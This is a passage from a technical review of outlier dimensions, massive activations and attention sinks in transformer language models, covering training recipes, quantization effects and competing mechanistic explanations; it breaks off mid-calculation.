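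They first tested whether learned gains in normalisation create the outliers. They compared LayerNorm (an older relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean), RMSNorm, and a version of RMSNorm with no learned parameters. Kurtosis became large with all three and was highest in the model without learned parameters. Moving the normalisation from before each block to after the addition to the residual stream did not prevent outliers either. Ahmadian and colleagues found that every gain in the OPT model with about 6 billion parameters equals exactly 1, so learned gains can't explain its outliers. Learned gains can still enlarge outliers, as Raman and colleagues saw in LLaMA-13B.

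He and colleagues then removed the normalisation before the attention and feed-forward blocks. To keep training stable without it, their Outlier Protected block multiplies each attention and feed-forward output by a factor below 1, roughly one over the square root of the number of layers, before adding it to the stream. It also normalises the queries and keys inside attention, because otherwise the scores can grow until each token attends to only one other token, which destabilises training.

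At 1.2 billion parameters, the new design and the standard one reached the same perplexity, 13.9. At 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold, their training losses also matched. Kurtosis, averaged over layers, exceeded 600 in the standard model and peaked below 10 in the new one. The 7-billion-parameter run used only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so it shows only that a model of this size can begin training without large outliers. In a longer run with 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, the new design's kurtosis stayed at least ten times lower than the standard design's.

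### Why similar tokens go with large outliers

To explain the effect, He and colleagues used signal propagation, the study of how the similarity between different inputs changes across a network's layers. Attention adds averages over tokens to each token's vector, which tends to make the vectors more alike. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, all tokens have the same vector in deep layers.

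Their argument rests on an identity. Take n tokens with d coordinates each, and rescale every token to length √d, as RMSNorm does apart from its gains. Then

kurtosis + C = d × (mean squared cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens).

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. C measures how strongly different coordinates vary together. It is the sum, over all pairs of different coordinates, of the squared average of their product, divided by d, so it is never negative.

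The identity follows from arranging the activations as a matrix X with one row per token. The entries of XXᵀ are dot products between rows, which give the similarities between tokens. The entries of XᵀX are dot products between columns; those on the diagonal give the kurtosis, and the rest give C. The squared entries of the two matrices have the same sum.

Because C cannot be negative, kurtosis cannot exceed the right-hand side, so large outlier dimensions are impossible if tokens are dissimilar. In the earlier example of a coordinate equal to 8 at every token, in a model of width 4,096, any two tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.28. Squaring that gives 0.079, and multiplying by 4,096 gives about 323, nearly all of the kurtosis of 324.

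The reverse does not hold, because similar tokens allow outliers but don't force them to appear. If every token were the same vector, with all its entries equal to 1 or −1, the similarity would be perfect, the kurtosis would be 1, and C would account for the rest. The identity also doesn't show whether similar tokens or outliers come first, because an outlier dimension with a constant sign makes tokens similar.

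The measurements are consistent with a link between token similarity and outliers. In the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the most extreme outliers (peak kurtosis above 1,000) also had the most similar tokens (peak average similarity above 0.8). Both measures peaked at about the same point in training, and scaling down the blocks' outputs reduced both. This is evidence that the similarity contributes to the outliers, though the scaling also changes the size of everything the blocks write.

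### The optimiser's share

The second part of the recipe is the optimiser. Language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which give every weight its own step size. This may be why large values concentrate in single coordinates. He and colleagues found smaller outliers when they lowered the learning rate or weakened this per-weight adjustment. Outliers also fell sharply, even in the standard architecture, when they used SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system and then rotates the result back.

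The team tested both changes on a 125-million-parameter OPT model, trained on about 12 billion tokens in mixed fp16 and 32-bit arithmetic. The first row of the table is for the original settings, and the other four are for runs with no dropout and a higher learning rate.

| Block | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original settings | AdamW | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
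| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change alone prevents most of the damage, and the two together leave a loss of only 0.16. Both changes also improve the model before rounding, so good prediction did not require the outliers here. Removing dropout raised the standard model's kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7, which conflicts with the Cohere study, where Ahmadian and colleagues found that less dropout made models easier to quantize. The effect of a single setting seems to depend on the rest of the recipe.

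### Longer training runs

Outliers might still return in longer training. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, making three changes to a standard LLaMA design. First, they replaced Adam with Muon for all weights except the embeddings. Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole, splitting the update into directions and sizes and making all the sizes equal. Second, they gave each RMSNorm a single gain for all coordinates instead of one per coordinate. Third, they added a learned matrix after the embedding table and another before the output layer, to spread any large values over many coordinates. These matrices can be merged into their neighbours after training.

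In trial runs of 100 billion tokens, they measured excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a Gaussian scores 0. It was 1,818.56 with Adam and 0.04 with all three changes. Muon alone only reduced it to 1,575, and Muon with one of the other two changes reduced it to 67 or 703, depending on the change. When a model was trained with all three changes on the full trillion tokens, kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, this model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam on the same number of tokens averaged 26.5, close to guessing on many of the tasks. The three changes made training take about 2% longer.

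Muon alone has only a weak effect on outliers, which matters for current models. Moonshot trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Given the evidence from Park and colleagues, that choice of optimiser does not by itself imply that a model lacks outliers.

Changes to the architecture can also reduce outliers without replacing Adam. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) adapted the Outlier Protected block for training in which every matrix multiplication inside the transformer blocks uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. The original block's training loss diverged in this setting. Training became stable once they froze the gains on queries and keys and normalised each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. With AdamW and 1.5 billion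 parameters, their design matched the loss of a Llama-style model while keeping kurtosis orders of magnitude lower in some activations, and a run of 420 billion tokens stayed stable. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter version on 20 billion tokens with no loss of quality. Outliers may therefore come less from normalisation itself than from its usual position at the input of each block.

Other methods keep the architecture and optimiser unchanged and penalise outliers directly. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that outlier dimensions emerge early in training, and that training with a kurtosis penalty and simulated rounding produced a competitive 4-bit model with 1 billion parameters. The 2026 method *TWEO* adds one term to the training loss and cuts the most extreme values from over 10,000 to under 20.

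### Does the recipe matter only in large models?

The Cohere study also gives some support to the view that scale matters. Ahmadian and colleagues first varied the training recipe in models with 410 million parameters and saw "very minimal degradation" from quantization, so they moved to models with 6 billion. If small models quantize well under any recipe, then a bad recipe does harm only when the model is large enough, and size is still part of the cause.

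This claim does not hold in general. In the 125-million-parameter OPT model, 8-bit perplexity ranged from 14.87 to more than 60 depending on the recipe, and the smallest fairseq model also degraded substantially under 8-bit rounding. The Cohere result is hard to interpret because the paper gives no scores for the 410-million-parameter variants. The fully trained model of that size lost 0.9%, more than the larger models lost under the same recipe.

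Size may still amplify outliers that the training recipe allows. OPT models lose more accuracy to rounding as they grow, and the largest fairseq models have the largest outliers. Testing this would require training the same bad recipe at several sizes, but Ahmadian and colleagues trained only their best recipe above 6 billion parameters. That recipe avoided the failure at 52 billion parameters, but their experiments don't show how a bad one would behave at that size. Park and colleagues, who reported kurtosis close to its minimum, trained smaller models and had not yet tried their method at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

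### Easy quantization is not the same as an absence of outliers

Much of the evidence for the recipe view comes from models that tolerate rounding. This evidence is indirect, because a model can have outliers and still tolerate rounding. LLaMA2-7B has massive activations and 10 outlier dimensions, more than the six in the fairseq model with 6.7 billion parameters, yet Paglieri and colleagues rounded it to 8 bits without trouble. How much rounding harms a model depends on the size of its outliers relative to ordinary values, the number of tokens they affect and the rounding method.

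A better rounding method can also hide outliers that are still in the model. With plain 4-bit rounding, the Adam-trained model of Park and colleagues had a perplexity of 14,476, compared with 46 for their outlier-free model. With SpinQuant, which rotates the activations to spread large values over many coordinates before rounding, the perplexities were 14.9 and 13.7. An interpretability researcher studying the Adam-trained model in its original coordinates would still find every outlier.

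Models can also quantize badly without large outliers. The Cohere variant that lost 1.36% had no outlier dimensions even at the lower cut-off of 4.2. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Beyond Outliers*. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimisers, stopped models of the same size at the same validation loss, and rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. Models trained with Shampoo, a relative of SOAP, had the highest max-to-median ratios and, above 125 million parameters, lost the least accuracy. Muon gave the lowest ratios, but at 1.5 billion parameters the Muon model scored 47.8% after rounding, against 62.5% for AdamW and 63.9% for Shampoo. Kurtosis predicted the results no better than the max-to-median ratio did.

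Vlassis and colleagues took both outlier measures at the output of the last block, where He and colleagues rarely found the most extreme outliers, so measurements in earlier layers might have predicted accuracy better. Vlassis and colleagues instead explain the result by arguing that an outlier measure reflects the rounding error made at one point but not how later layers enlarge or shrink it. They split the error at each layer into error inherited from earlier layers, new error made there and an interaction between the two. The accumulated error at the end of the network did track accuracy.

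The training recipe also affects this accumulated error, and not necessarily through outliers. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked open models with up to 32 billion parameters over up to 15 trillion training tokens. Rounding error and validation loss diverged once the learning rate began to decay, largely regardless of how much data the model had seen. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes a training run in which tolerance to 4-bit rounding collapsed while the kurtosis of the weights was falling.

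## The view that massive activations are a learned bias for attention

Some training recipes prevent extreme values without making the model worse, which suggests that a model can work without them. But in a model that already has massive activations, setting as few as two of them to zero can destroy its ability to predict text. Sun and colleagues (2024) concluded that massive activations supply a constant that attention depends on. The case for this starts with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

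### Dropping the first tokens from memory

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store keeps growing in a long conversation. Xiao and colleagues tried keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but prediction got much worse once the first tokens dropped out, as in the Llama-2-13B test described earlier. The table gives perplexity on a collection of books for four other models, by the number of initial tokens kept alongside the recent ones.

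| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so removing even a meaningless token can greatly change the head's output. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and 20% to all the others. If the first token is removed, each remaining weight becomes five times as large, and the head's output grows by about the same factor. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training.

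Xiao and colleagues also trained models with 160 million parameters, one of them with a learned placeholder token at the start of every text. That model reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only the placeholder and recent tokens, while a standard model needed two initial tokens along with recent ones to reach 18.05. Training with a dedicated sink also made the model more dependent on having one. Without the placeholder, its perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the standard model without its first tokens.

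### Values that hardly vary

Sun and colleagues (2024) connected attention sinks to massive activations by showing that attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. In LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations are in coordinates 2100 and 4743. In Mixtral-8x7B, they are in coordinates 2070 and 3398, reach 7,100, and occur at the first token, at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues suggest that such tokens are convenient places to store a constant, because every text has a first token and overwriting a full stop loses little information.

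Massive activations have nearly constant values across inputs. Over 100 text sequences, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, or about 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the variation was about 1%. For activations of ordinary size, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The team then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

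This is why they call massive activations biases. In a linear layer y = Wx + b, the bias b is the same for every input, and the layer needs it even though it carries no information about x. The averaging test is a little weaker than it looks, because it changes each value by only a few percent and so shows only that the model doesn't use these small variations. The zeroing test provides the evidence that the constant matters.

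That second result does not hold for every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both interventions on many more models, with the usual start-of-text token in place. The table shows some of the perplexities they reported on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
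| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting massive activations to their mean values is harmless in every model tested, so the finding that they are effectively constant generalises well. How much a model depends on them ranges from completely to not at all, and doesn't follow model size. Within the Gemma 3 family, setting them to zero raises perplexity from 9.79 to 10.21 at 1 billion parameters, from 6.88 to 172.25 at 4 billion, and from 5.49 to 5.52 at 12 billion. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be affected. Papers still often describe massive activations as important biases, for instance *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*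 (2026), but this description fits the LLaMA models much better than OPT or Phi-4.

### The constant part of the attention output

To see where the constant enters, Sun and colleagues (2024) split a head's output at each token into the contribution of the sink tokens and the contribution of all the others. With a single sink s, the output at token k is

outputₖ = pₖ·vₛ + (1 − pₖ)·uₖ,

where pₖ is the attention weight on the sink, vₛ is the sink's value vector, and uₖ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. After normalisation, a token with massive activations looks almost the same whatever word it stands for, so vₛ is nearly constant. In LLaMA2-7B, the sink contribution within a given layer was almost identical from token to token and from prompt to prompt.

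The formula also allows the sink to be read as a scaling factor. The weight pₖ appears in both terms, so a head that puts more weight on the sink also shrinks the contribution of everything else. If pₖ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the second term falls to a fifth of its size. When vₛ is small, the sink has little other effect. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, therefore describe the outliers as context-dependent scaling factors. In LLaMA2-7B, they observed that the attention to sink tokens varies between about 20% and 95% across heads and tokens, which is hard to explain with a fixed bias.

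### Explicit biases in GPT-2

If a model builds massive activations to obtain a bias, it should not need them when the architecture provides one. Sun and colleagues (2024) gave each head of a GPT-2 model an extra learned key k′ and value v′, which take part in the softmax as if they belonged to one more token:

output = softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′]/√d) · [V; v′].

They trained a standard GPT-2, a GPT-2 with a learned placeholder token, and this model with explicit biases on about 2 billion tokens each. All three predicted text equally well. Massive activations formed in the first two but not in the third, where most of the attention went to k′.

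The extra key and value seem to prevent massive activations more by letting a head scale down what it takes from the text than by adding a constant to its output. Adding only a learned constant v′ did not prevent them. An and colleagues compared five forms of attention in GPT-2, and only two prevented outliers. One puts the extra key and value inside the softmax, and the other multiplies the head's whole output by a learned factor, so both can scale down what the head takes from the text. Another form, which adds pₖ·v′ to the output but leaves the contribution of the other tokens at full size, did not prevent outliers.

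Fixing both k′ and v′ at zero also lets a head scale down its output somewhat, but massive activations still formed in the GPT-2 model that Sun and colleagues trained this way. This may be because the extra token's score is then always zero, so a head would have to push the scores of all real tokens far below zero to bring its output close to zero. A learned key can instead give the extra token a high score for some queries and a low score for others.

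The result has not held consistently in other models. Owen and colleagues reproduced it in GPT-2, although their model with explicit biases did worse on a commonsense test throughout training. In a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, the same change did not remove the massive activations. The largest was 1,416 without the biases and 1,512 with them, and attention went to the extra key for a few layers before returning to the start-of-text token. Zeroing the massive activations in GPT-2 changes perplexity by less than 1%, so the clearest success of explicit biases comes from a model that barely depends on the activations they replace. In support of this view, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports no massive activations in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with a learned sink in its attention, though the model still has outlier dimensions.

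Qiu and colleagues also tested whether large values are needed during training, by capping the values in the residual stream of models with 2 billion parameters. Training diverged with a cap of 100 or lower. When they gave attention a gate that can scale its output down directly, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, though the loss was 0.003 higher. The standard model therefore needs large values mostly because of attention.

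### A way for a head to do nothing

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) argue in *Quantizable Transformers* that a model needs to scale attention down because heads often have nothing useful to add. In BERT-base, they found that more than 97% of the outliers in the last layers were at separator tokens, full stops and commas. A head linked to the most frequent outlier coordinate gave nearly all its attention to those tokens, whose value vectors were small. Its output was therefore close to zero and barely changed the residual stream.

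The argument from there to huge activations has three steps:

1. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so a head can come close to doing nothing only if the sink's score is far above the others. With 1,000 other tokens at equal scores, keeping their combined weight below 1% takes a gap of about 11.5, since e^11.5 is roughly 99,000.
2. Normalisation shrinks whatever the previous layer wrote. To produce such a gap after it, the earlier feed-forward block has to write a very large value.
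3. Because the weights never reach zero, the gradient always favours a slightly larger gap, and the outliers keep growing for as long as training lasts.

Bondarenko and colleagues tested this with two changes to attention. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1, so they can be exactly zero. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1. In BERT-base, the largest activation fell from 735 to 21.5 with clipping and to 39.2 with gating, and perplexity after 8-bit rounding fell from 1,294 to below 5 with either. Gating also worked in OPT models, reducing the largest activation from 428 to 67.2 at 1.3 billion parameters. Clipping failed in the 125-million-parameter OPT model, where kurtosis rose about elevenfold. It should have worked there too if exact zeros were all that mattered, and the team had no explanation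 for the failure.

A theoretical result supports the claim that attention needs a sink, though not that it needs massive activations. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink to solve a task in which a head should act only when a trigger appears. Single-layer models trained on the task put almost all their attention on the first token whenever the trigger was absent.

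Trained language models contain heads of this kind. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes one in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. Its value vector is largest for the apostrophe and smallest for the start-of-text token.

### A guard against over-mixing

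Barbero and colleagues also offer a reason why so many heads should be idle. Attention makes tokens' vectors more alike, and in a deep model or a long text they can become too alike. A head that attends to a sink with a small value vector mixes in almost nothing, so sinks slow this process.

They express this as a bound on how much a small change to token i at the input can alter token j after L layers:

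influence of i on j ≤ C^L × (sum over all paths from i to j of the product of attention weights along the path).

C is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. At each layer, a path either moves to another token or stays in place. If sinks take 80% of the attention, the weights between ordinary tokens are a fifth of what they would otherwise be, and a path with three moves between tokens contributes 1/125 as much. More layers, more heads and longer texts all add paths, so Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. The formula gives an upper limit, so actual mixing may be far lower, and the derivation ignores how the change affects the attention weights.

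In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" changed the representations of the other tokens much more when the start-of-text token was missing. That comparison is hard to interpret because Gemma models predict text worse without that token. The training experiments are better evidence. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. Attention sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 tokens and became much more common as the context grew, while the final losses were similar.

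They found that the share of heads giving the first token more than 80% of their attention on average rose with model size in Llama 3.1, from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. This fits the prediction, but the do-nothing account can explain it too. The larger models have many more heads, so the number below the 80% threshold also rises, from about 550 to 1,360 to 3,500. The largest model, with 16,128 heads, could have more specialised heads that are each idle on most text.

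### Damping the gradients that collect at a sink

Neither account explains why the values are so large. Each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, so only a vector's direction affects it. In a vector of width 4,096 whose other coordinates are around 0.2, a value of 100 already makes up 98% of the squared length, so raising it to 2,000 hardly changes the direction. The attention the first token receives also depends on direction. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token's keys are smaller than those of other tokens but score highly because they point the same way as the queries.

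Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the reason in training, where the size of the vector does matter. Training sends gradients backwards through the network, and attention weights route them just as they route values. If aₜₛ is the attention that token t pays to token s, and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t, then the gradient at the value of token s is

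Σₜ aₜₛ·gₜ, summed over s and all later tokens.

When hundreds of later tokens attend to a token, it receives gradients from all of them. Chen and colleagues found that in models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

On its way back into the residual stream, the gradient passes through RMSNorm, which multiplies its length by at most γ/RMS(x), where γ is the largest gain. To keep it below a target τ, it is therefore enough that

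RMS(x) ≥ γ·‖g‖/τ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the incoming gradient. In the example above, raising the large value from 100 to 2,000 increases the root mean square from about 1.6 to 31, so this limit on the gradient becomes about 20 times tighter. Chen and colleagues propose that models learn massive activations because they protect the rest of the network from the gradients at the sink.

If the proposal is right, weakening those gradients by other means should shrink the massive activations but not the sinks. To test this, the researchers trained models with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C), with C learned for each head. Sink tokens have small value vectors, so V-scale lets little gradient pass back through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of its neighbours fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The massive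 activations shrank markedly and the sinks remained. Because V-scale also changes the values themselves, the researchers trained a control that altered only the gradients, and the massive activations shrank there too. The control's training no longer follows the true gradient of the loss, which could have other effects, but this result is the most direct evidence that gradients influence the size of massive activations.

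McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, confirmed part of the mechanism and pointed out its limits. When they removed large coordinates one at a time from a 51-million-parameter model, the product of the gradient's length and the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the damping depends on the whole vector. Removing the largest coordinate in their model changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so that coordinate contributed little to the damping. In LLaMA2-7B, removing the larger of the first token's two massive activations would halve the root mean square.

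The bound also gives only a sufficient size, with no penalty for exceeding it, so it can't explain why massive activations stop growing. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay is much of the reason they stop. The activations' peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, and without decay they did not peak during the run.

### Where the accounts conflict

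The three accounts lead to different predictions. The context-length effects in the table's first and last rows follow from the formulas above, but the researchers who proposed the accounts have not tested them.

| Account | Larger models | Longer contexts | What should prevent massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Same effect expected, stronger with longer training | Wider score gap, growing with the logarithm of length | A gate, or exact zeros in attention |
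| Over-mixing | More and stronger sinks | More and stronger sinks | No direct prediction |
| Gradient damping | No direct prediction | More gradient collects at the sink | Weaker gradients at the sink |

Context length should separate the first two explanations, because a head can have nothing to do in a short text as well as in a long one. Sinks are nearly absent at a length of 128 tokens, which favours over-mixing. But Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base on sequences of at most 128 tokens and still found strong outliers, with attention concentrated on separators. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because BERT's tokens can attend in both directions and Barbero and colleagues counted only sinks at the first token. Over-mixing across many layers also cannot explain the sinks in single-layer models trained on the trigger task. Having nothing to do is evidently enough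 for a head to form a sink, while depth and context length may determine how many heads use one.

A second conflict is over whether a sink adds something to the head's output, as a bias would, or adds nothing, so that the head has no effect. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, an image transformer. Some sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual size. Others, in deeper layers, had values of normal size and added nearly the same vector to every position. In the paper's interventions on image models, zeroing the value had little effect for the near-zero sinks and a clear effect for the others. Language models may contain the same mixture, but these tests did not cover them.

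Researchers also disagree about whether sinks need massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2024) and Bondarenko and colleagues hold that the large values allow a head to concentrate its attention. In the gradient account, the sink comes first and the large values develop in response, and the V-scale models keep their sinks after their massive activations have lost most of their size. Sun and colleagues (2026) also separated the two, and argue that massive activations act as constants for the whole network while sinks steer individual heads towards nearby tokens. The V-scale experiments reduced massive activations without eliminating them, so a sink in a standard model may still need a moderately large value, with gradients accounting for the rest of its size.

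## How a massive activation forms and draws attention, step by step

In a trained model, massive activations form anew each time the model processes a text. Sun and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens, mainly in LLaMA2-7B. In the sentence "Summer is warm", for example, attention first turns the vector for "Summer" towards a particular direction. A feed-forward block in the second layer then amplifies that direction enormously, and normalisation makes the result almost identical for every first token. Other papers describe the amplification step differently, but most describe parts of the same calculation.

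### The first token has only itself to attend to

"Summer" has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head, and each head outputs the token's own value vector. The attention block as a whole then computes

output = M·h, with M = the sum over heads of W_O·W_V,

where h is the token's normalised vector, and W_V and W_O are the matrices that produce a head's values and write its output to the stream. The matrix M is the same for every text. At any later position, the output also depends on the tokens that came before.

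Sun and colleagues found that this fixed map turns nearly all first tokens towards one direction. They placed every token in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary in the first position, and 31,887 of the 32,000 developed massive activations there, though they rarely did so later in a text. Most of the other 113 were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values during training.

An experiment by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, supports the idea that isolation matters and position does not. In LLaMA2-7B, they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it and left the attention of later tokens unchanged. That token became a new sink. Their explanation is that averaging many value vectors pulls the result towards the overall mean, while a token that attends only to itself keeps its full deviation from the mean.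 To test this, they left the token's attention alone and enlarged the deviation directly:

o′ = μ + λ·(o − μ),

where o is the output of the averaging step at that token and μ is the mean value vector. Raising λ also turned the token into a sink. Multiplying the whole of o by the same factor did not, so a larger output is not enough.

### Quadratic amplification in a feed-forward block

The feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input:

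y = W_down·(SiLU(W_gate·h) ⊙ W_up·h).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. In LLaMA2-7B, the vector inside the brackets has 11,008 entries, called hidden units. Let gᵢ and uᵢ be the rows of W_gate and W_up for hidden unit i, and let Dₖᵢ be the entry of W_down that connects unit i to coordinate k of the residual stream.

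Sun and colleagues observed that in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU leaves the gate values of tokens with massive activations almost unchanged. If one replaces SiLU(z) with z, coordinate k of the output becomes

yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ·(gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀUₖh, with Uₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ·gᵢuᵢᵀ.

Because hᵀUₖh and hᵀUₖᵀh are the same number, one can replace Uₖ with its symmetric part, Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors s₁, s₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so

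yₖ ≈ Σₘ λₘ·(sₘ·h)².

In the coordinates that carry massive activations, a single eigenvalue is far larger than the rest. Keeping only that term gives the rank-one approximation yₖ ≈ λ(s·h)². Normalisation gives h a length of √d (the learned gains can be folded into W_gate and W_up), so s·h = √d·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the token's vector and s. Therefore

yₖ ≈ λ·d·cos²θ.

(The last line of the derivation in the paper has √d·cos θ, without the square.)

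Ordinary inputs can produce such extreme outputs because of the factor d. For a vector in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output averages λ. For a vector that points exactly along s, the output is d times larger, or 4,096 times in LLaMA2-7B. An eigenvalue of about 2.5 gives an output of 2,557 when the cosine is 0.5, but only about 26 when it is 0.05.

The dominant eigenvalue comes from a few hidden units that have unusually large entries in W_down and whose rows gᵢ and uᵢ point along nearly the same line. Each of these units contributes a matrix close to a multiple of ssᵀ. The same units write to several coordinates, so those coordinates share the direction s and become large together, in a nearly fixed ratio. The four largest values in LLaMA2-7B fit this pattern, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547, and 802 is 1.68 times 477.

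### Persistence and cancellation

The block adds its output to the residual stream, where the large values stay because blocks in the middle of the network typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates. Near the end, one or more blocks add almost the same large values with the opposite sign, which brings the coordinates back to an ordinary range. Sun and colleagues call the blocks that create the large values step-up blocks and those that cancel them step-down blocks.

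Layer numbers in the table start at 1. The step-up layer for Llama 3 8B comes from *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024). All step-up blocks are feed-forward blocks, and so are the step-down blocks unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Layers | Step-up | Step-down | Vocabulary with massive activations in first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 99.65% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 (attention) | 99.65% |
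| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 2 | 32 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 (attention) | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45, 46, 47, 48 (attention) | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 (attention) | 99.93% |

*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) had already reached a similar explanation by approximating layers as linear maps. A layer's leading singular direction, the input direction it amplifies most, predicted the sudden growth of a token's vector. Negative eigenvalues in a late layer explained the vector's sudden shrinking.

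### How delimiters come to resemble first tokens

Full stops and line breaks also develop massive activations in some models, although they have earlier tokens to attend to. Sun and colleagues trace this to the gains of the early normalisation steps. The embeddings of these delimiters are nearly parallel to the vector of gains, so multiplying by the gains lengthens them more than the embeddings of other tokens. In many heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before. Its attention output is therefore close to M·h, as for a first token, and it ends up near the same direction s.

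This account does not explain why LLaMA2-7B has massive activations only at the first delimiter. Experiments on Mistral-7B by Oh and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Without a start-of-text token, Mistral-7B had massive activations at the first full stop and none at the first token, so the vocabulary results above do not extend to every model. When a start-of-text token came first, it had massive activations and the full stop had none. When the start-of-text token came after the full stop, both had them. A full stop may attend to an earlier start-of-text token when there is one and to itself otherwise, which would explain these results, but Oh and colleagues did not test this.

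### Normalisation makes these tokens nearly identical

From the third layer on, every block of LLaMA2-7B reads a normalised copy of Summer's vector. Using the average values that Sun and colleagues (2024) measured, 2,557 and −1,507, and a typical value of 0.2 for the other 4,094 coordinates, the root mean square is

√((2,557² + 1,507² + 4,094 × 0.2²)/4,096) ≈ 46.4.

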